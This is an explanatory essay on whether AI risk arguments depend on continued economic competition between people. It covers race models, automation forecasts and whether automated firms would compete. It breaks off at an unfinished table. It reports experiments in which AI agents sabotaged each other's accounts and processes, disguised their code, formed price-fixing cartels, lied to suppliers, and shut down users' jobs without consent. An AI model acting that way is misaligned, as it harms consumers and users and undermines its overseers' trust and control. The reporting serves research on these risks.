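# Which AI risk arguments depend on continued economic competition between people

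## What it means for a risk argument to assume human competition

Researchers usually describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to serious harm. A threat model specifies the actors, their motives and the conditions that have to hold. In many of these accounts, rivalry between people leads firms to cut testing so they can launch first, states to build weapons because other states are building them, and companies to hand decisions to AI because their competitors already have. These examples describe an economy in which people do most of the work and run and own the firms. If AI takes over some or all of those roles, some threat models may stop applying, and others may apply with more force.

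A familiar example involves two firms. One has a new AI model ready except for three months of safety tests. It learns that its rival will launch in six weeks, so it skips the tests and releases a system with a dangerous fault. The story has four ingredients:

- several independent actors, since a firm with no rival has nobody to beat;
- people making the decisions, here the managers who choose to skip the tests;
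- an economic reward for winning;
- something scarce to win, such as customers who will sign with only one supplier.

The managers' choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Suppose testing lowers the firm's chance of launching first by Δ. The first firm to launch earns W and the second earns L. Delay also costs the firm c in wages and lost sales, with or without a rival. On the other side, testing lowers the chance of an accident by r, and an accident would cost the firm D. A firm that cares only about expected profit skips the tests when

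Δ × (W − L) + c > r × D

If Δ is 20 percentage points, W is $10 billion, L is $4 billion, c is $0.1 billion, r is 5 percentage points and D is $10 billion, testing costs the firm $1.3 billion and saves it $0.5 billion in expected accident losses, so it skips the tests. If an accident would cost the public $100 billion, the same tests would save the public $5 billion in expected losses, but the firm would still skip them.

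### Taking the ingredients away one at a time

One can test how far an argument relies on human competition by removing each ingredient in turn. The conclusion may still follow, become weaker or become stronger, or the argument may turn into a different one.

If the two firms merge, they are no longer independent actors, so Δ falls to zero. The left side of the inequality shrinks to c, or $0.1 billion, and the merged firm tests. But if delay by itself cost $0.6 billion, even a firm without rivals would skip the tests, because it bears only part of the harm an accident would do. So the conclusion is weaker without competition, but it doesn't disappear. The extreme version of this change is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival anywhere in the world. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several powerful actors, human or AI, coexist without one dominating. Some worries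 grow stronger under a singleton, such as the worry that one group will use AI to entrench itself in power, because no rival can stop it.

Scarcity affects the firm's decision through the gap between W and L. If the second firm to launch earns $9 billion instead of $4 billion, testing costs $0.3 billion and the firm tests, even though it still has a rival and wants the money. Removing the economic reward has a similar effect on a firm that cares only about profit. But governments may want to be first for military reasons. An argument based on that motive is about an arms race between states and needs its own evidence.

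Replacing the human managers with AI changes little by itself, because the inequality has no term for who makes the choice. An AI manager instructed to maximise profit faces the same numbers and skips the same tests. The result could change if the AI differed from a human manager in what it wants or in its ability to make a deal with the rival firm's manager. The argument therefore also depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, users or owners want. It matters whom the AI is aligned with, since a manager perfectly aligned with shareholders who want the launch would skip the tests, while one aligned with a cautious developer might refuse to.

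Competition plays a smaller part in many threat models than in the story of the two firms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts dangers by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks that emerge as AI spreads through society. It lists race dynamics separately, with accidents and corporate indifference, among several amplifiers that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. On this view, removing competition would usually weaken an argument rather than refute it. But the classification is meant for teaching, and Grey and Segerie acknowledge that most real risks would combine several causes. It also doesn't measure how much each danger would shrink if the racing stopped.

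### Three stages of automation

"AI takes over the economy" can mean at least three different things, and they remove different ingredients.

Automated labour means that AI and robots do nearly all paid work, though people may still own and direct firms. An automated firm has AI managers as well as AI workers, regardless of who owns it. A further step is an economy in which AI systems own property and buy things, so that what firms produce depends on AI systems' wants as well as people's.

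A firm could automate all its labour and still be run by people. OpenAI already works a little like a firm moving towards automated labour. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", which works under human direction and can complete clearly specified tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Owners might keep people in these roles long after AI does all the research, because they don't trust AI to make those decisions or because the law requires a person to be responsible for them.

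AI could do every job at a firm without owning it. Many shareholders today collect dividends from companies whose decisions they have never influenced. A fully automated firm could likewise pay its profits to people and sell all its products to them. The stages could also arrive in a different order. For example, someone could give an AI agent a budget and let it buy things while people still do most jobs.

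Automating labour ends most competition between people for jobs, but human managers still run rival firms, so the example of the skipped tests still applies. Once firms are automated too, people no longer make the decisions and compete only as owners. When AI systems also own and buy things, people may have no stake in the competition at all. The number of independent actors need not fall at any of these stages, and none of them makes customers, land or energy plentiful. Competition could continue throughout, unless one actor gets so far ahead that the others cannot catch up.

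Timing also matters, because some arguments concern the transition to automation and others concern the world after it. An argument about the transition can be sound even if competition later ends. If competition with a rival leads a firm to release a dangerous system in 2027, the damage happens then, even if a single company runs the world in 2045. An argument about the later world must either include reasons to expect some form of competition to persist or not depend on competition.

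### How much weight experts give to competition

The best available figures on the danger of racing come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the severity of 24 risks over the following five years. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

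One of the 24 was "competitive dynamics", defined as a "race" in which AI developers or "state-like actors" rapidly develop and deploy AI "to maximize strategic or economic advantage", and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition includes three of the four ingredients. There are several actors, there is an advantage to gain, and the word "race" implies that not everyone can have it. The fourth, human decision-makers, is assumed rather than stated, as one would expect for the years to 2030.

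The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics will cause catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are, without new measures aimed at AI. Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisational-scale harm to things like democratic norms, so the threshold is far below human extinction.

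Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In that future, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%. The chance from dangerous capabilities falls by about as many points, from 21.5% to 12%. For concentration of power it falls from 18% to 11%, and for inequality and unemployment it is also 11%.

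| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |

The fall in the figures for competitive dynamics could mean that experts think racing is unusually easy to fix, though Saeri and colleagues are careful not to claim that. The experts may have believed that mitigations were already under way, or the high starting figures may have left more room to fall. The mitigations were also described so briefly that different experts probably imagined different policies. Still, it seems significant that the figure for concentration of power, a danger that requires no race, stays above 10% when the figure for competitive dynamics does not.

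The 16.6% is not the share of total AI risk that would vanish if competition ended. The categories overlap, so a rushed release that helps someone build a weapon could count under three of them, and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. Their numbers also summarise beliefs, not observed frequencies. The study stops at 2030, so it bears mainly on the transition. Still, the specialists ranked competition level with weapons as a source of harm, and that claim depends on who will be competing, so it matters how long the competitors will be people.

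### How far automation has come

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can finish. Its latest evaluations of public models appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

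The growth rate of the task lengths AI can complete is more certain than the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings contain a systematic error.

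Work inside companies looks much less automated than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. A 2.3-fold error in the human timings cannot account for a gap that size, so most of it probably reflects the difference between tidy test problems and messy work. If real work improved at the same pace as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put it about five doublings, or a year and a half, behind. Naam's data suggest that it is improving more slowly.

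OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

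AI's main weakness is judgment, which counts against expecting automated firms soon. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of a manager's job. If this pattern lasts, AI will do most of the work at many firms well before it runs them, and people will keep making the competitive decisions for a while.

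How long economic competition between people will continue is disputed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who expected slower progress earlier in the year, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

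Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up AI research enormously without more computing power or much new real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027. Even Erdil's dates seem to have moved closer. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, to take another three decades.

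Some economists' reasoning, based on the principle of comparative advantage, suggests that full automation in the strict sense may never come, because human work would keep some value even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 programs or plan 100 events in an hour, and a person can write one program or plan ten events. In the time it takes to plan one event, the AI could write one program, but the person could write only a tenth of one. Total output is therefore highest if the person plans events and the AI writes code.

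The reasoning correctly shows who should do which task, but it doesn't determine the wage. The person's ten events would take the AI six minutes. If anyone can rent another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, no employer who cares only about the result will pay the person more than ten cents an hour. The wage stays high only while AI capacity is scarce and expensive, or where customers want a human for the job, as they may in sport or companionship. People earning ten cents an hour could live well only if they also owned shares in AI firms or received a public income funded by taxes on those firms.

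## Whether fully automated firms would still compete

Automated firms would compete only if there were more than one of them, they made their own decisions instead of fixing prices together, and there was something worth winning. Automation affects each of these conditions, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

### How large one firm could grow

Hiring, training and supervising people is slow, which limits the size of firms today. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, argues that automated firms would escape most of these limits. A company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it, each with the same skills and unwritten know-how, and pay only for the computing power. It could also copy managers and whole teams that had worked well together. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers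 with copies of a single AI chief executive, which would review every change to the company's code and conduct every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies had learned. Because all the copies would have the same aim, none would put its own career ahead of the firm's profits. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it on the market. Suppose a part costs a carmaker $125 to make, $100 for production and $25 for management. Buying it costs $120, with $115 going to the supplier and $5 to negotiating and checking the contract, so the carmaker buys it. If AI managers cut the management cost to $5, the carmaker can make the part itself for $105. Patel uses Coase's theory to predict that AI firms will probably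 be much larger than today's firms.

But AI would make buying cheaper too. If AI negotiators cut the cost of the contract to $1, and competition among automated suppliers cuts the price to $103, buying costs $104 and the carmaker goes back to its supplier. So the size of firms depends on whether AI lowers costs within firms more than between them. Firm size also depends on who can use the best AI. A firm with exclusive use of it can expand into one industry after another, but if anyone can rent it, a newcomer can staff a rival firm almost at once.

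Local knowledge has traditionally favoured small firms, or at least independent branch managers. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late and what sells before a festival, and a head office could never collect and use such details for every shop. AI could record much of this knowledge and process it centrally. Assets that work best together, such as warehouses, lorries and shops, would then be more efficient under one owner, and industries would become more concentrated.

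Today's AI agents fall far short of the almost perfect communication that Patel expects between copies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts each held privately, taken together, favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Mythos 5, a very capable Claude model, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

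Anthropic also compared 45 agents that could coordinate on a shared forum with agents that searched separately for security flaws in software. The coordinated group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. In a harder project, in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together, making one agent the chief executive barely helped. Older models left much of their work unmerged as the groups grew, and most newer ones avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files heavily and still finished most of what it started. Coordination problems in large groups seem to be shrinking, but they haven't disappeared.

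Even a perfectly coordinated firm would need chips and electricity for every copy it ran, and factories and power stations take months or years to build. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that the firm would also need an outside measure of whether its plans worked, which profits and losses supply. A firm that bought nothing from outsiders and had no rivals could go badly wrong before anyone noticed. Antitrust law is another limit, but it may be only a weak one, because a firm that grows by copying its own staff needs no merger for authorities to block.

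### Whether a lead would last

One firm could also come to dominate by improving its AI faster than its rivals improve theirs. Suppose AI helps to design better AI, so that a firm's capability doubles at regular intervals, and a rival follows the same path some months behind. If the lead is *L* months and the doubling time is *T* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

If one AI has a six-month lead over its rivals and capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 64, and if it doubles every week, the factor is about 67 million. One AI can get far ahead of the rest only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up.

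This formula assumes that progress is exponential. If improvements get harder to find, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's shrinks over time. For example, if capability grows with the square of time, a leader with a six-month head start is 2.25 times as capable as its rival when the rival has been working for a year, but only 1.21 times as capable when the rival has been working for five. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, the ratio keeps growing, and even a short lead can become overwhelming.

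Most of the evidence points to slower doubling. Developers have to multiply the resources they put into training to get steady gains in performance. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader six months ahead has time for only one or two generations. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found for task length, a six-month lead means handling tasks 3.2 times as long. That advantage is useful in business, but task length is a poor guide to how much of a market a firm could take. Progress could also speed up if an AI system learned new skills without retraining, as people do, or rewrote the software around the model in days.

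A leading firm would then have to use its better AI to take control of the market before its rivals caught up. It could buy up all the chips, but that would take enormous capital. It could lobby governments to ban its rivals, but that might be slow because elections come years apart. Sabotaging its rivals' computers would be quicker, but whether that worked would depend on how well AI could defend them.

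Dominance could also come gradually. A larger firm has more to reinvest, so it may grow faster and eventually take over the rest. The usual obstacle is that the smaller firms can see this coming. If a leader has 40% of an industry's capacity and three rivals have 20% each, it can beat any one of them but not all three together. The rivals have good reason to share technology with each other or refuse to deal with the leader until the balance is restored.

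A few powerful firms looks like a more likely outcome than a single one. The case for this is not strong, because it assumes that automated AI research will hit roughly the same bottlenecks as human research.

### Whether copies of one model would be rivals

Ten delivery companies with different owners might all rent the same AI model as their manager. If copies of the model sided with each other, the companies might in practice act as a single firm, even though they would still be competitors on paper.

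Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of a model don't automatically side with each other. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. Over four hours, the copies generally concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another copy's. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy locked the others out or the conflict was never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one copy had won by force. The copies' instructions mattered more than what they had in common. By the same logic, if ten owners with conflicting interests each used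 a copy of the same model as a manager, those managers could still compete.

The newer models' truces often involved cleaning up the damage and asking a person to decide. These truces could mean that future AI managers will settle disputes more readily than people do, but an automated firm might have nobody to ask, or its owner might tell it to keep fighting.

Copies could in theory cooperate for a different reason, which the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A player who treats the other's choice as fixed does better by defecting. But two identical copies facing identical situations will probably choose alike, so the only realistic results are $3 each or $1 each, and a copy that took this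 into account would cooperate. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated version and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy, as this reasoning predicts, but they also all defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

Managers who think alike can weaken competition even when every firm wants to win. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time independently gave their branch of the project the same name. Ten firms with managers this similar might enter the same market, launch the same product and overlook the same opportunity. Using different models helps less than one would expect. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a test with four options, wrong answers chosen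 at random would match only a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, including models from different companies.

Statistics offers a rough way to count independent opinions. If *n* firms each forecast demand, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten firms with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. So a market of near-identical AI managers could have plenty of rivalry over customers and still lose much of the variety that competition normally brings. Real firms would differ more than laboratory copies do, because each would have its own data, history and instructions.

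### Whether AI sellers would fix prices

Independent firms can still agree not to compete. The incentive to do so is easiest to see with *n* identical sellers that could together earn a profit of π per period at a high price. If they share it equally, each gets π/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly all of π once, but the others then retaliate and profits fall to zero. If δ is the value today of a dollar next period, keeping the agreement pays when

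(π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For two sellers to sustain a high price, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5, and for eight it must be at least 0.875. Software can notice and answer a price cut within a day, and at ordinary interest rates a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today, so δ is close to 1. In this simple model, fast pricing would let even thousands of sellers sustain a high price. In practice, the obstacles are reaching an agreement and punishing sellers who break it.

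Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that fairly simple programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that have brought the highest rewards. They competed in a repeated Bertrand market, where sellers choose prices and buyers favour the cheapest.

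Language models don't need that kind of training in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Innocent-looking changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. These results arose partly because the agents were wary of starting a price war. Sellers can also avoid competing without discussing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AI sellers that chose how much of several products to supply divided the market between them.

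Agents agree on prices more openly when they can talk. Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a Bertrand market, all with the same wholesale cost. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, also reports that every model it covers used a message channel to form cartels.

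The most detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in this version. Its successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

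The cartels were fragile. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how one collapsed. The sellers were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. If three sellers would otherwise have shared the customers equally, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin would nearly triple a seller's profit for the day. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It complained to Sol and cut its own price to $2.14. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement. This price cut was far too mild to deter cheating, since it left the price only a cent below the agreed minimum. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with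 two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi.

Newer models have behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The models hadn't become honest in general, because all three lied to suppliers. But they did compete, and each earned less when it shared a location than when it ran a business alone:

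| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance with two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Four games is a small sample, and some of the lost income probably reflects shared customers rather than lower prices. Still, the change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 shows that putting AI in charge of prices does not inevitably lead to price-fixing. Developers can apparently train it away, or remove it by accident while changing something else.

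Regulators may find automated firms' pricing harder to control from outside. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, by Anto and Vazquez, tested pairs of AI sellers under three kinds of supervision: a system that only recorded their prices, one that asked them to revise a price once, and one that could veto it. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price down to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best to requests for revision, which brought its price below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices high under all three. A rule that works for one model might therefore fail when firms switch to another.

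All these markets are small, and in Anthropic's and Andon Labs' tests no new seller can enter during a game. In a real market, high prices attract new sellers. If anyone can copy a competent AI manager, new sellers should appear quickly, and a cartel would last only where something else, such as patents or a shortage of chips, keeps them out.

### When separate agents fail to cooperate

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that AI agents struggled to cooperate when they had to divide something scarce, although price-fixing gives the impression that they cooperate easily, perhaps too easily. The paper compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and five models. In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others,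 users wanted code merged before a deadline, or urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

For the first two tasks, the table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, it gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. Agents in the teams could message each other.

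| Task | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Without messages, the teams sharing the computing budget almost completely failed, scoring 7% and 2%. But at the clinic, teams of most models did at least as well without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

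The agents mostly failed to organise themselves, and open conflict was less common. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. But the GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, though presumably not for the users whose jobs were shut down or shrunk. In a fourth task, arranging group orders and bookings, agents often committed to an order or booking before reading their messages. One user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent had it in view when it committed in only 47% to 67%.

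Simple rules closed much of the gap between the teams and the single shared agent. With 4 or 8 users sharing the computing budget, a team whose leader was told to rank jobs by value beat the shared agent. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. So the problem was more the lack of a leader or rule to set priorities than the use of separate agents.

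The difference from price-fixing probably lies in what the agents had to agree on. A minimum price is a single number that everyone can see, and it benefits every seller. Dividing a budget means that someone has to accept less, and each agent has only part of the information needed to decide who. Automated firms might therefore keep prices high together while still competing for chips, port space or electricity. However, the agents in Paliskara and colleagues' study served individual users and were not told to maximise profit, so the results bear only indirectly on how companies would behave.

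### What firms would compete for

Firms need customers, and many customers today pay with their wages. A reader of Patel's essay objected that a company that replaces its engineers also reduces demand for other companies' products. Google, which depends on advertising by other companies, would indirectly hurt itself by replacing its engineers.

Demand would change, as the objection says, but it would not have to disappear. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, paying $60 in wages and $40 to the owners of firms, land and patents. If automation ends wages and output stays the same, the owners receive the whole $100. Firms would then sell to those owners, to governments that tax them, and to people who receive public payments. Total spending would fall only if the new recipients held on to money that workers used to spend, though this does not settle how people without wages would live.

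Firms also sell to other firms. A chipmaker sells to data centres, which may sell to AI developers, which may sell to automated factories. If AI systems came to own property, they could be the final buyers as well.

Full automation would change the rewards for winning more than it would change the number of buyers. Patel expects intellectual property and specialised data to become a firm's main advantage once skilled labour is easy to copy. General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it without stealing them. In industries where such assets decide who wins, the first firm to acquire them may earn far more than the second.

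Automated firms with equally good AI and data would still compete for physical inputs. If each of ten firms could turn a megawatt of power capacity into $1 million of revenue a year, with other costs of $0.4 million, they would bid up the megawatt's price to nearly $0.6 million a year, and almost all the profit would go to the power plant's owner. A firm that stopped bidding would close, so the firms could compete very hard even for almost no profit.

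It is less clear whether AI managers would pursue profit at all. Patel thinks automation would remove conflicts of interest inside a firm but worsen the one between managers and shareholders, since an AI chief executive would know everything about the business and shareholders would know almost nothing. If shareholders couldn't tell growth for its own sake from sound investment, a firm might keep competing for market share long after its owners stopped benefiting.

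### Three cases

The possible outcomes fall roughly into three cases, which affect the decision to skip safety tests differently. In the inequality for that decision, Δ stood for the increase in the chance of launching first, W − L for the difference between first and second prize, and *c* for the cost of delay itself.

**Many rival automated firms** are likely if anyone can rent or copy good AI, if capability takes long to double compared with the time rivals need to catch up, and if size brings few savings. Prices then stay close to costs. Both Δ and W − L remain above zero, so firms are still under pressure to skip tests. If the firm in second place loses access to power and chips, W − L could be larger than it is now.

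**A few automated firms could collude** only if something kept newcomers out, such as the cost of training a leading model, and the firms could watch each other and punish cheating. Collusion ends competition only over what the firms have agreed on. Firms that fix prices may still race to launch new products, and high prices can intensify that race because each new customer is worth more. If the firms agreed on launch dates too, Δ would fall towards zero for as long as the agreement held, though Andon Labs' vending machines suggest it might not hold for long.

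A single automated firm could be left without rivals because its AI improved many times over before anyone caught up, because it alone controlled an essential input, or because it bought the others. Δ is then zero, as it was when the two firms merged. Rivalry might continue inside the firm. Patel suggests that the firm could run an evolutionary process on its departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. Departments run by copies of one model would then compete for a shared budget, much as the agents in *Worse Together* did.

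The answer could differ by industry. One firm might make all the advanced chips while thousands of automated restaurants compete for diners. In AI development, a few large firms seem the most likely starting point because a leading model needs so much computing power. It is much harder to predict whether they would collude, since two successive versions of Claude behaved in opposite ways.

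## The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) generalizes the example of the skipped safety tests from two firms and one launch to any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It assumes that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that a team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Many later models of AI races extend this one or dispute its results. The model is simple enough that one can check, parameter by parameter, how far the argument depends on competition between people.

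### How the model works

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

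The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while skill can be worth ten, so dropping precautions rarely changes the result. If µ is 0.5, the least skilled team can beat the most skilled one by being reckless while the other is careful.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can measure a difference in money as well as hatred. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same payoffs in a two-player model and treats e as the size of the winner's advantage. In the earlier example, the first firm to launch earned $10 billion and the second earned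 $4 billion. If a disaster would leave both with nothing, e is 0.6, because the second firm earns 60% less than the first.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since developers know what resources they have but not how hard powerful AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so one can look for a Nash equilibrium, a safety level that no team gains by changing while the others keep theirs.

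Suppose every team chooses s, and one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team was just behind its best rival. Wherever that rival's capability lies, the chance that the team's own capability is less than ε below it is ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises the team's expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The expected benefit of the shortcut is therefore

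ε × se/µ

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

This applies when µ is below en. When µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With µ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk to 0% with two teams and 60% with five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the benefit of a shortcut stays the same, while a team that expects to win only one race in five has less reason to worry about what happens when it wins.

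The formula applies only to two or more teams, because its derivation assumes there is a best rival to overtake. A single team gains nothing from a shortcut and chooses complete safety, whereas the formula would wrongly give s = 0.5 for µ = 0.5 and e = 1. In this model the only reason to hurry is to beat another team, while in the earlier example even a merged firm might skip its tests if delay were expensive enough.

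### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two versions of their model in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to discourage the runner-up.

Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by a gap g. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to just under s − g, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most g/e, so the leader chooses s = g/e, or complete safety if g is larger than e. At e = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.9 takes a 10% risk of disaster, and one with a gap of 0.1 takes a 90% risk.

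The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
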